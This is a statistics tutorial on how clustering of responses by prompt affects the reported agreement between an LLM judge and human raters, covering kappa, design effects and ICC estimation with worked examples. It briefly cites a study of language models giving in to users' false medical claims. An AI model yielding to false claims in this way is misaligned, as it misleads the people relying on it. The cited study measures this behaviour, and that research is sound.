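# Intraclass correlation in the grades of an LLM judge, and what it does to reported agreement with human raters

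## Model graders, agreement with humans, and clustered data

An LLM judge, or model grader, is a large language model that grades the outputs of other models. Researchers use one when the output is open-ended, such as a summary, a clinical note or a piece of advice, because there is no answer key and expert graders would be slow and expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, counted 134 studies that used LLM judges in medicine between January 2023 and February 2026.

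LLM judges make mistakes, so researchers usually check them against people. Humans and the judge grade the same sample of responses, and the researchers report how well the grades match, often as a single number such as "85% agreement". The margin of error around that number depends on how many independent comparisons the sample contains. There are often fewer than there seem to be, because several responses answer the same prompt (the task or question given to the model being graded), and a prompt that leads the judge to misgrade one response may well lead it to misgrade the others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the observations in a group are, such as the comparisons for one prompt. Researchers can use it to work out how many independent comparisons the sample is equivalent to.

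### Validating a judge against human grades

An LLM judge's grades depend on the model, the judge instruction (the text that tells the model what to grade and how), the grading scale and the sampling settings. A judge configuration is one combination of these, and a validation result holds only for the configuration that was tested.

When a study has several annotators, researchers have to decide what counts as the human grade. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares the judge's label with the aggregated label of its five human annotators, and also reports how well the annotators agreed with each other. The choice of reference can greatly change the reported agreement. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

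Suppose a team picks 100 prompts and collects four responses to each. A human and a judge then mark all 400 responses pass or fail, with these results:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Human: fail | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which the two grades match, here (280 + 60) / 400 = 85%. It is also the mean of an agreement indicator, which is 1 for a response if the grades match and 0 if they do not. Methods for estimating the error of a mean therefore apply to percent agreement.

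Some of that 85% comes cheaply. A judge that passed every response would still agree with this human three times in four. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if each grader assigned passes and fails at random, at their own usual rates. The human passes 75% of responses and the judge 80%, so C = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, and kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. The two graders achieve a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

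Researchers often use kappa when one grade is much rarer than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa for that reason and reports 0.75 for a Gemini judge, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Li, Li and colleagues mention a data set with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.59, and attribute the gap to one dominant category. That may be right, but the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which an even split between two grades would also produce. Kappa is normally well below raw agreement even when no category dominates.

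For scores on a scale, many studies report the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the judge's scores, plotted against the human's, fall on a rising straight line. It does not depend on the level of the scores, so a judge that marks every response one point below the human has a correlation of 1 and a percent agreement of zero. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's deviations. It adds a kappa at the pass mark because a judge can rank the answers well and still put the line between pass and fail in the wrong place.

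In the healthcare review, the median agreement rate was 0.83 (13 studies), the median kappa was 0.78 (10 studies) and the median correlation was 0.69 (13 studies). These medians are not directly comparable because they measure different things and come from different sets of studies.

Percent agreement, kappa and the ordinary Pearson correlation do not depend on which prompt each response answers, so shuffling the prompt labels across the 400 responses leaves all three unchanged.

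### Responses that share a prompt

The judge in the example disagrees with the human on 60 of the 400 responses, so percent agreement is 85% however the disagreements are distributed across prompts. They could be all four responses to each of 15 prompts, perhaps because those questions depend on a fact the judge gets wrong, with perfect agreement on the other 85 prompts. They could also be scattered at random across the 400 responses.

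The amount of evidence behind it depends on how the disagreements are distributed, though. If the judge matches the human on either all four responses to a prompt or none of them, the result for one response determines the other three. The team then has only 100 independent observations, rather than the 400 it would have if the disagreements fell at random.

The ICC puts a number on where a data set lies between these extremes:

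ICC = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

Each cluster is a prompt with its four responses, and the observations are the agreement indicators. The between-cluster variance describes how much the judge's underlying agreement rate differs from prompt to prompt, and the within-cluster variance is the remaining variance among responses to the same prompt. The ICC is 1 when the judge disagrees with the human raters on either all or none of the responses to each prompt, and close to 0 when the disagreements are scattered at random. It is also the correlation between the agreement indicators of two responses to the same prompt. Researchers estimate it from the grades by analysis of variance or by fitting a model.

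Suppose the ICC is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. With 85% agreement, the total variance of the indicator is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The variance between prompts is three tenths of that, or about 0.038, so the judge's agreement rate would vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

The cost in precision follows from a short piece of algebra, which Kish (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, gives in much this form. Add up m observations that each have variance V. If they are independent, the variance of the sum is mV. If every pair has correlation ICC, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ICC × V, and the total becomes mV + m(m − 1) × ICC × V. Dividing the second result by the first gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

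design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, which is the raw number divided by the design effect. For the 400 graded responses, with m = 4 and an ICC of 0.3:

design effect = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and effective sample size = 400 / 1.9 ≈ 211

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect, in this case from about 1.8 percentage points to about 2.5, while the estimate of 85% does not change.

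These tools come from survey sampling. Interviewing a dozen households in one village is cheaper than visiting a dozen villages, but neighbours resemble one another, so survey statisticians needed to know how much precision they lost. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965 and stress that a design effect applies to one particular estimate. The 1.9 above applies to percent agreement, and a kappa or a correlation from the same 400 responses would need its own design effect.

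The simple formula also assumes clusters of equal size and observations of equal weight. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology*, report that clusters in the Norwegian part of the European Social Survey averaged about 19 people but varied so much in size that the right cluster size to use in the formula was 44. A validation set with two responses to most prompts and fifty to a few would have the same problem.

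Medical researchers adopted the same arithmetic for cluster randomised trials, which assign whole clinics, schools or districts to a treatment instead of individual people. Patients at the same clinic share its staff and habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike. ICCs in this field are mostly small. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median ICC of 0.01 across its primary-care studies and cites an earlier collection with a median of 0.045.

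A small ICC can still produce a large design effect, because the design effect also depends on cluster size. Jawad, Prevost and Gale (2026), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, used records of 417,675 babies in England and Wales. For the number of days a baby spent on the neonatal unit, the ICC among babies in the same unit was 0.045, but a trial with 40 babies per unit would have a design effect of about 2.8. Among babies of the same mother the ICC was 0.57, but the design effect was only 1.06, because most mothers have one baby at a time and the average cluster held 1.1 babies.

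A validation set with four responses per prompt has small clusters, more like the mothers than the neonatal units, so the ICC has to be fairly large to reduce the effective sample size much. Whether it is that large depends on the prompts, the responses and the judge. If a team grades 40 responses to each of ten prompts, the clusters are much larger, and an ICC of 0.05 is enough to reduce the 400 responses to an effective sample of about 136.

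### The other intraclass correlation

In the literature on LLM judges, "ICC" often refers to a different quantity, which measures how consistently several raters score the same items. From here on, "reliability ICC" refers to that quantity, and plain "ICC" keeps the meaning it had above.

The reliability ICC and the ICC of a validation set are easy to confuse because both are the ratio of between-group variance to total variance, but their groups differ. For a reliability ICC, each group is a single response, and the observations are the scores that different raters gave it. If the raters agree, most of the variance lies between responses, so a high ratio is desirable. For the ICC of a validation set, each group is a prompt, and the observations are agreement indicators for different responses to it. A high value here means that later responses to a prompt add little new information about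 agreement.

*Intrarater Reliability* (Gwet, 2008) works through cholesterol readings from ten people, each measured twice, and obtains a reliability ICC of 0.973. This is an excellent result for the laboratory, because nearly all the variation comes from real differences between people. But if a researcher uses the same 20 readings to estimate the population's average cholesterol level, they don't count as 20 independent observations. The design effect is 1 + 1 × 0.973 = 1.973, so the effective sample size is 20 / 1.973, or about 10. Because the laboratory is so consistent, each person's second reading adds almost no new information about the population.

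*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability ICC for LLM judges. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The paper models each score as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and a residual. The reliability ICC for a single rater is the item variance divided by the sum of the item, rater and residual variances. Because the denominator includes rater variance, a consistently strict rater lowers the ICC but would not change the Pearson correlation.

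To compare humans with LLMs, they averaged the human scores and the LLM scores separately for each item and treated the two averages as two raters. The reliability ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. They recommend paying attention to the choice of scale, and 0–5 had the highest ICC overall. However, its lead over 0–100 is small for 150 items, and the order varies by benchmark. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best.

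The ICC differs much more between benchmarks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for STS-B, where raters score how similar two sentences are, and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Yet the LLMs were slightly closer to the humans on MT-Bench, with an average gap of 8.5% of the scale against 10.2% on STS-B. A reliability ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the items' scores, so it can be low simply because the responses all deserve similar scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues also warn of a "reliability illusion" in pooled figures. The six LLM judges looked highly consistent as a panel over all the items (0.944), but much less so on MT-Bench alone (0.632).

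*BenGER* computes the reliability ICC among the human reviewers only, and uses it as a ceiling when interpreting the judge's agreement with them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that kappa with quadratic weights is also an estimate of a reliability ICC. This version of kappa is for ordered scales and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The chapter also warns that judges that share a bias, such as favouring whichever response comes first, can agree with one another very well and all be wrong.

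None of these figures can be used as the ICC of a validation set. The 0.853 from the grading-scale study measures how closely average human and LLM scores match on the same items. The design effect depends instead on how much a judge's disagreements with humans cluster by prompt, which can only be estimated from data with several responses per prompt. Using 0.853 with four responses per prompt would give a design effect of about 3.6 and reduce 400 graded responses to an effective sample size of 112.

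## Two ways clustering can make agreement look better than it is

People who say clustering "inflates" an agreement figure may mean either of two problems, and a study can have one without the other. The first is false precision, where the figure is right on average but its margin of error is too small because the team counted correlated comparisons as independent. Correcting this requires a wider interval. The second is a misleading level, where the figure is high because the judge's grades and the human grades both rise and fall from prompt to prompt, but the user needs a judge that can tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. Measuring that ability requires a different statistic.

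### The variance of mean agreement

Suppose a team draws k prompts at random and collects m responses to each. Every prompt has its own underlying agreement rate p, the rate at which the judge would match the human over a very large number of responses to it. Across all the prompts the team might have drawn, these rates have mean A and variance B. For a given prompt, the m agreement indicators are independent of one another. The observed agreement is the average of all km indicators, and its variance has two parts:

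variance of mean agreement = B / k + W / (km)

B is the between-cluster variance in the ICC, and W, the average of p(1 − p), is the within-cluster variance. Their sum is V = A(1 − A), the variance of a single indicator. Substituting B = ICC × V and W = (1 − ICC) × V gives the variance for independent comparisons, V / (km), multiplied by the design effect.

The two-part version makes it easier to see how much extra data would help. More responses per prompt reduce only the W term. In the earlier example, the 400 responses to 100 prompts gave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points at an ICC of 0.3. Grading another 400 responses would lower it to 2.2 points if they answered the same prompts and to 1.7 if they answered 100 new ones. Even unlimited responses to the original prompts would lower it only to about 2.0.

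A team that ignored the clustering would report a 95% interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%, when it should be 80.2% to 89.8%. An interval that narrow would miss the true rate about 15% of the time instead of 5%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a milder case, a text classifier with about three texts per person and an ICC of about 0.1. The design effect was about 1.2, and an ordinary bootstrap that ignored the clustering covered the true value about 92% of the time.

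The size of the problem depends mostly on how the data set was built. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies an ICC of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, because hardly any prompt appears twice.

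These calculations assume that the team wants to generalise to new prompts. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to adjust depends on how researchers sampled the data or assigned the treatments, and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify an adjustment. Suppose a hospital's judge will only ever grade answers to the same 100 standard questions. Those questions are then the whole population, so the B term drops out and the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is smaller than even the naive figure of 1.8. But a team that publishes an agreement rate for a judge usually expects others to use the judge on their own prompts, in which case the B term belongs in the calculation.

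Clustering can also make a comparison between judges more precise. If two judges grade the same responses, some prompts will probably be hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one agreement rate from the other. The same effect appeared in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, in which four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. For the overall naming rate, the ICC of 0.258 gave a design effect of 5.90, which reduced the 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. For comparisons between models, the shared prompts improved precision, so applying the same design effect would have increased the standard error when it should have decreased. The standard error of a difference between judges should therefore be calculated from the differences themselves, still grouped by prompt.

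### Why the design effect leaves the figure alone

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated. Each agreement indicator in the example has expected value A, so their average does too, whatever the ICC. The design effect changes only how far one study's result is likely to fall from A. Almost the same holds for kappa and the Pearson correlation, which have small biases that shrink as the number of prompts grows.

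Dividing an agreement figure by a design effect is therefore a mistake. In the example, it would turn 85% into 45% (85 / 1.9), well below the 65% that the two graders would reach by chance. The result would also fall as the team collected more responses per prompt, even if the measured agreement stayed at 85%. With 40 responses per prompt and the same ICC, the design effect would be 12.7 and the "corrected" agreement 7%.

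*Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) compared two assessments of 200 eyes from 100 premature infants. Trained readers without medical degrees graded photographs, and an ophthalmologist's examination served as the reference. The readers identified 83.7% of the eyes that needed referral. Allowing for the correlation between an infant's two eyes left that figure unchanged, as it should, and increased the width of its 95% confidence interval from 22.4 to 23.2 percentage points.

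In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used a design effect properly when validating an LLM judge that classifies whether a model has given in to a user's false medical claim. They checked the judge on about 48 trials for each of ten medical questions. They assumed an ICC of 0.05 for agreement between judge and rater, which gives a design effect of 3.35, and raised the number of trials they needed accordingly. They did not reduce the kappa of 0.866 they reported.

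With clusters that large, the effective sample size depends heavily on the ICC. An ICC of 0.05 makes the 480 trials worth about 143 independent ones. If it were 0.3, they would be worth about 32.

### When prompts have different numbers of responses

Clustering can affect the agreement rate itself if that rate depends on how many responses a prompt has. Suppose 50 prompts have two responses each and another 50 have six, again 400 in all. The judge matches the human on 94% of responses in the first group and 82% in the second. Agreement is then 85% averaged over responses and 88% averaged over prompts.

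Both figures are correct, but they estimate different things. Statisticians call this informative cluster size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate it with a fictional trial where a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of ten people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of a hundred. The average effect is 1.4 per participant and 3 per cluster. For a difference between treatments, the two averages differ only if the effect varies with cluster size. For a plain mean such as percent agreement, they differ if the agreement rate itself varies with cluster size, which is a weaker condition.

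This could easily happen in a validation set if a team collects extra responses to prompts it knows are difficult, or samples from usage logs in which common requests appear many times. If the logs reflect the work the judge will do, the average over responses is probably the one to report, since it estimates the share of future grades that will match. If the number of responses per prompt is an accident of data collection, or the team cares about the typical task, each prompt should have equal weight. *Saturation in G* (2026) covers both options with one formula that has a weight for each cluster. A weight equal to the cluster's size gives the average over individuals, and a weight of 1 gives the average over clusters.

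Some standard software gives neither figure. Kahan and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models, and generalised estimating equations that assume equal correlation within clusters, weight each cluster according to both its size and the ICC. In the example, with an ICC of 0.3, such a model would estimate agreement at about 86.7%, and a different ICC would change that estimate. A plain average with the chosen weights avoids the problem, provided its standard error allows for the clustering. The problem doesn't arise if every prompt has the same number of responses.

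### Correlated grades and correlated agreement

In a data set of graded responses, the human grades, the judge's grades and the agreement indicators each have their own ICC. Only the ICC of the agreement indicators belongs in the variance of mean agreement, because the team is averaging those indicators. The other two ICCs can be very different from it, as shown by two constructed cases, each with 100 prompts and four responses per prompt.

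In the "uniform prompts" case, all four responses to a prompt get the same human grade, which is pass for half the prompts and fail for the other half. The judge gets each response wrong with probability 0.1, independently. Two of its grades for the same prompt match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Because grades are split evenly between pass and fail, the correlation between the two grades is twice that probability minus one, or 0.64. But the judge's errors are independent, so the agreement indicators have an ICC of 0.

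In the "reversed prompts" case, each human grade is like an independent toss of a fair coin, pass or fail. The judge matches the human on every response to 90% of prompts and reverses every grade on the other 10%, as it might if it had the wrong answer key for a yes-or-no question. Reversed coin tosses are still independent and fair, so the ICC of the judge's grades is 0. But the four agreement indicators for a prompt are either all 1 or all 0, so their ICC is 1.

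| | Uniform prompts | Reversed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 90% | 90% |
| ICC of the human grades | 1 | 0 |
| ICC of the judge's grades | 0.64 | 0 |
| ICC of the agreement indicators | 0 | 1 |
| Correct standard error | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error using the ICC of the judge's grades | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |

A team that used the ICC of the judge's grades would report far too much uncertainty for uniform prompts and half the true uncertainty for reversed prompts.

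Real data usually fall between these extremes. Ying and colleagues published the results for both eyes of each infant, and their counts give an ICC of about 0.76 for the ophthalmologist's findings and 0.65 for the readers' grades. The readers matched the ophthalmologist on both eyes of 79 infants, one eye of 14 and neither eye of 7, which gives an ICC of about 0.42 for agreement. The right design effect for percent agreement is therefore 1.42, rather than the 1.65 obtained from the ICC of the readers' grades.

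Anglin makes the same choice for text classifiers and calls the relevant quantity the homogeneity of performance within a person's texts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies repeated classifications of the same items and computes correlations only among items with the same true label. These correlations therefore reflect differences in error rate between items, not differences in their labels.

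This also limits what a validation team can borrow from other studies. The ICC of 0.258 in *Who Gets Named* describes how often responses to a prompt name someone, so it would be the wrong number for a judge that graded those responses. Ping and colleagues found that the rate at which models give in varies more between medical questions than between models. That is clustering in the outcome, and their judge's errors could be spread evenly across questions.

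### A misleading level

The uniform prompts also show that the level of agreement can be misleading. The judge has 90% agreement, a pooled correlation of 0.8 with the human grades and a correctly computed interval of about three points either side. But the data don't show that it can tell a better response from a worse one to the same prompt, because the human grades for a prompt never differ. A judge that ignored the responses and graded only on how easy the prompt was could reach 100% agreement.

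With reversed prompts, the agreement and the pooled correlation are again 90% and 0.8, but all of the correlation comes from differences within prompts. If the human passed one response to a prompt and failed another, the judge would put the two in the right order nine times in ten. Its interval has to be twice as wide as for uniform prompts, but this judge is much more useful for choosing between responses than the one with uniform prompts.

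Machine translation offers a real example close to the uniform case. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) describes a scoring program whose only input is the sentence to be translated. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that a version of this program had a pooled correlation of 0.262 with human scores, ahead of half the 26 metrics compared, but a correlation of zero among translations of the same text. LLM judges can have a milder form of the problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that a GPT-5 judge had a pooled correlation of 0.47 and a correlation of 0.27 within prompts.

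A larger sample does not help with this, because it narrows the interval around a pooled figure that may still be the wrong one for the task. Landesberg does accept pooled measures for comparing whole models across many prompts, where nobody has to choose between responses to a single prompt.

| What the user wants to know | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
| How often will the judge match a human on responses like these? | Percent agreement, with equal weight for each response |
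| How often will it match a human on a typical prompt? | The average of the prompts' agreement rates, with equal weight for each prompt |
| How far could the agreement figure be off for new prompts? | Its standard error, with a design effect based on the ICC of the agreement indicators |
| How far could it be off for new responses to the same prompts? | The standard error from variation within prompts only |
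| Which of two judges matches humans more often? | The difference in agreement on the same responses, with a standard error grouped by prompt |
| Can the judge pick the better of two responses to one prompt? | Within-prompt agreement |

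## Estimating the correlation among responses to the same prompt

The examples so far assumed a value for the ICC. In a real validation study, the team has to estimate it from its own graded responses. The calculation is short, but it requires a record of which responses share a prompt.

### Laying out the data

The simplest layout has one row for each grade the judge gives, so a response that the judge grades three times has three rows.

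| Column | What it holds | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An identifier for the task or question | The usual cluster |
| Source document | The passage, patient record or template behind the prompt | A wider cluster, if several prompts share it |
| Response | An identifier for the graded text | Stops repeated grades from passing as new responses |
| Responding model | The model that wrote the response | Agreement may differ between models |
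| Judge configuration | Judge model and version, judge instruction, scale, sampling settings | A validation result holds for one configuration |
| Repeat | 1 for the first grade under a configuration, 2 for the second, and so on | Shows how much the judge varies by chance |
| Judge grade | The grade, or a note that the output was unusable | Half of the agreement indicator |
| Human grade | The reference grade, with each annotator's own grade if there are several | The other half |

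Summary counts cannot replace these rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Those four cases are prompts, not individual responses, so readers cannot work out from them what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or how strongly the harmful ones clustered.

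One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. Responses are nested in prompts because each response answers only one prompt. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when several judge configurations grade the same responses. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses both arrangements. On the benchmark MT-Bench, each tested model wrote ten responses to each of 80 prompts, and five judge models graded every response.

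Crossed factors, such as judge configuration and repeat, add rows to the data without adding responses. To estimate the ICC described here, a team should keep one judge configuration and one repeat, so that each response has one row. If it kept three repeats, the analysis would treat them as three different responses to the prompt. Judges tend to give a response the same grade each time, so the ICC would usually come out too high.

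Repeated runs are still worth recording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study with only one run per combination cannot separate random noise from a real interaction, such as one judge's consistent trouble with one model's answer to one question.

### Choosing the cluster

Responses are often grouped at two levels, by prompt and by the document the prompt is about. A reading test, for example, may have several questions about each passage and several responses to each question. If the judge misreads a paragraph of the passage, the same error can affect its grades for responses to different questions. Clustering by document is therefore safer than clustering by prompt, which treats responses to different prompts about the same document as independent. Clustering by document also accounts for correlation among responses to the same prompt, because those responses share a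 document.

Suppose the 400 responses come from 20 documents, with five prompts per document and four responses per prompt. The agreement indicators for two responses have a correlation of 0.3 if the responses share a prompt and 0.1 if they share only the document. Each response shares a prompt with three others and only the document with another 16, so the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 + 16 × 0.1 = 3.5 and the effective sample size is about 114. Grouping by prompt would give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 211. Grouping by document gives a larger design effect, even though the average correlation within a document is only 0.13, because each cluster has 20 responses instead of four.

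This leaves the team with only 20 clusters, instead of 100, for estimating the ICC. Sometimes the top level has too few clusters to use at all. Three benchmarks, for example, provide almost no information about how agreement varies between benchmarks in general, so it is better to report each one separately and cluster by document or prompt within it.

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients share a doctor and doctors share a practice. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* used the doctor, the practice or both as clusters, depending on each trial's design and the data available.

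### The analysis-of-variance estimate

Take k prompts with m responses each. Let r be the share of a prompt's responses on which the judge matches the human, and A the overall agreement. Analysis of variance compares two quantities:

between-prompt mean square = m × (sum of (r − A)² over prompts) / (k − 1)

within-prompt mean square = m × (sum of r(1 − r) over prompts) / (k(m − 1))

The within-prompt mean square estimates the within-cluster variance directly. The between-prompt one is too large to serve as the between-cluster variance, because the prompts' observed rates would differ by chance even if their underlying rates were identical. The estimate therefore subtracts the chance part:

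between-cluster variance = (between-prompt mean square − within-prompt mean square) / m

Suppose a pilot has six prompts with four responses each, and the judge matches the human on 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 responses per prompt. That is 16 agreements out of 24, so A = 0.667.

| Prompt | Agreements | r | (r − A)² | r(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0 |
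| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.1875 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Sum | 16 | | 0.958 | 0.375 |

The rest follows from the two sums:

- between-prompt mean square = 4 × 0.958 / 5 = 0.767
- within-prompt mean square = 4 × 0.375 / 18 = 0.083
- between-cluster variance = (0.767 − 0.083) / 4 = 0.171
- ICC = 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.083) = 0.67
- design effect = 1 + 3 × 0.67 = 3.0
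- effective sample size = 24 / 3.0 ≈ 8

Grading more responses to these six prompts would hardly help. The responses to one prompt provide at most as much information as 1/ICC independent observations, no matter how many are graded. This limit also follows from the sample-size formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* With an ICC of 0.67, the limit is about 1.5 independent observations per prompt, or nine for all six.

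If prompts have different numbers of responses, m in the formula for the between-cluster variance becomes (N − S/N) / (k − 1), where N is the total number of responses and S is the sum of the squared cluster sizes. The result is slightly below the average cluster size. Lesnoff and Lancelot's R function *iccbin* estimates the ICC for yes-or-no data of this kind.

An ICC of 0.67 would be extraordinarily high in a medical trial. Chatfield and Farewell (2019), in *In cluster randomised trials with binary outcomes*, argue that plausible values do not exceed the smallest of the overall rate, one minus that rate, and 1/3. For the pilot, that limit is 0.33. The ICC is 1/3 if the clusters' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, because the variance between clusters is then 1/12 and the total variance is 1/4. A higher ICC requires rates concentrated near 0 and 100%.

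That would be strange for hospitals but less so for prompts, where one wrong fact can make every grade wrong. Four of the six prompts in the pilot have a rate of 0 or 100%. A value above the ceiling is a good reason to read the prompts where the judge failed, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate.

### Mixed models and estimating equations

A linear mixed model treats each agreement indicator as the sum of an overall mean, a prompt effect and a residual, and estimates the variances of the prompt effect and the residual. In the R package lme4, the formula is `agree ~ 1 + (1 | prompt)`. Adding a term for the document would separate the two levels of nesting.

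With equal cluster sizes, the model gives the same estimate as analysis of variance unless that estimate is negative. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial with simulated LLM grades, Kishore (2026) found that the two estimates matched to three decimal places. The model also works with missing grades. When Kishore deleted 3% of the grades at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001.

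Agreement indicators are zeros and ones, so many analysts would choose a logistic mixed model instead. It places the prompt effects on the log-odds scale, where a prompt's rate can never go below 0 or above 100%. The trouble starts when the software reports an ICC, which usually has this form:

latent ICC = prompt variance on the log-odds scale / (prompt variance on the log-odds scale + π²/3)

The π²/3 in the formula, about 3.29, is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The formula gives the correlation between the unobserved continuous scores that the model assumes underlie each yes or no. Percent agreement is an average of zeros and ones, so its design effect depends on the correlation between those zeros and ones.

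The two correlations can differ greatly, because the same change in log-odds moves a rate near 50% much more than a rate near 0 or 100%. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but raises a rate of 99% only to 99.6%.

*Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) reports both versions of the ICC for people with type-2 diabetes in 430 British general practices. For a first stroke, which 0.4% of patients had, the latent ICC was 0.274 and the ICC on the proportion scale was 0.010. In a practice with 241 diabetes patients, the median in the data, the design effect would be about 67 with the latent ICC and 3.4 with the proportion-scale ICC. Martin and colleagues got the proportion-scale ICC, the usable one, by fitting a linear mixed model to the yes-or-no outcomes. They recommend doing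 this when planning a trial, even if the final analysis will be logistic.

Large latent correlations also appear in research on language models. Ping and colleagues fitted a logistic model to single-turn medical questions and estimated a standard deviation of 4.21 between questions and 1.16 between models. These values imply a latent correlation of about 0.79 between two models' answers to the same question, for an outcome that occurs in 2.5% of trials.

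Converting a latent ICC also requires the overall rate. Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009) warn in *The Intra-Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials* that the usual ICC has no direct relation to the logistic model's parameters.

Mixing the latent and analysis-of-variance formulas is worse than using either approach alone. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the latent formula as the common choice for binary outcomes and then gives the analysis-of-variance formulas for the variances. Putting the pilot's between-cluster variance of 0.171 into the latent formula would give an ICC of 0.05 instead of 0.67.

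Logistic models can also fail to fit small data sets. This happened in *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes*, which instead used the Fleiss-Cuzick method, a direct formula for yes-or-no data, and obtained an intraclass correlation of 0.0157. The same formula gives 0.63 for the six-prompt pilot.

Generalised estimating equations avoid the problem of scale. The analyst specifies a model for the mean and a pattern for the correlations, and the method estimates the correlation from the residuals of pairs in the same cluster. The estimate is on the outcome's own scale, which is one reason Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Modeling of Cluster-Period Means and Intraclass Correlations in Stepped Wedge Designs*, prefer this approach for trials. They also warn that with few clusters the residuals are too small, because the mean was fitted to the same data.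 For the pilot, which has only six prompts, their basic formula gives an ICC of 0.63 and their correction raises it to 0.82.

For a single judge configuration with similar numbers of responses per prompt, analysis of variance or the linear mixed model is enough.

### Estimates that break down

The analysis-of-variance estimate of the ICC is negative whenever the prompts' agreement rates vary less than they would by chance. If the judge matched the human on exactly three of the four responses to every prompt, the estimate would be −0.33. When the true ICC is zero, about half of studies will get a negative estimate.

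Researchers usually replace a negative ICC estimate with zero, which makes the design effect 1. Zhu and colleagues did this for the variance between responses to the same prompt, which came out negative for two of their five models on MT-Bench. They explain that a zero here means the variance is negligible beside the residual noise, not that it is absent. Truncation makes an average of ICCs from several judges too high, so the average should use the raw values. *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, uses Bayesian estimation for ratings of clustered subjects. This keeps variance estimates positive without truncation, but with few clusters the results depend on the prior.

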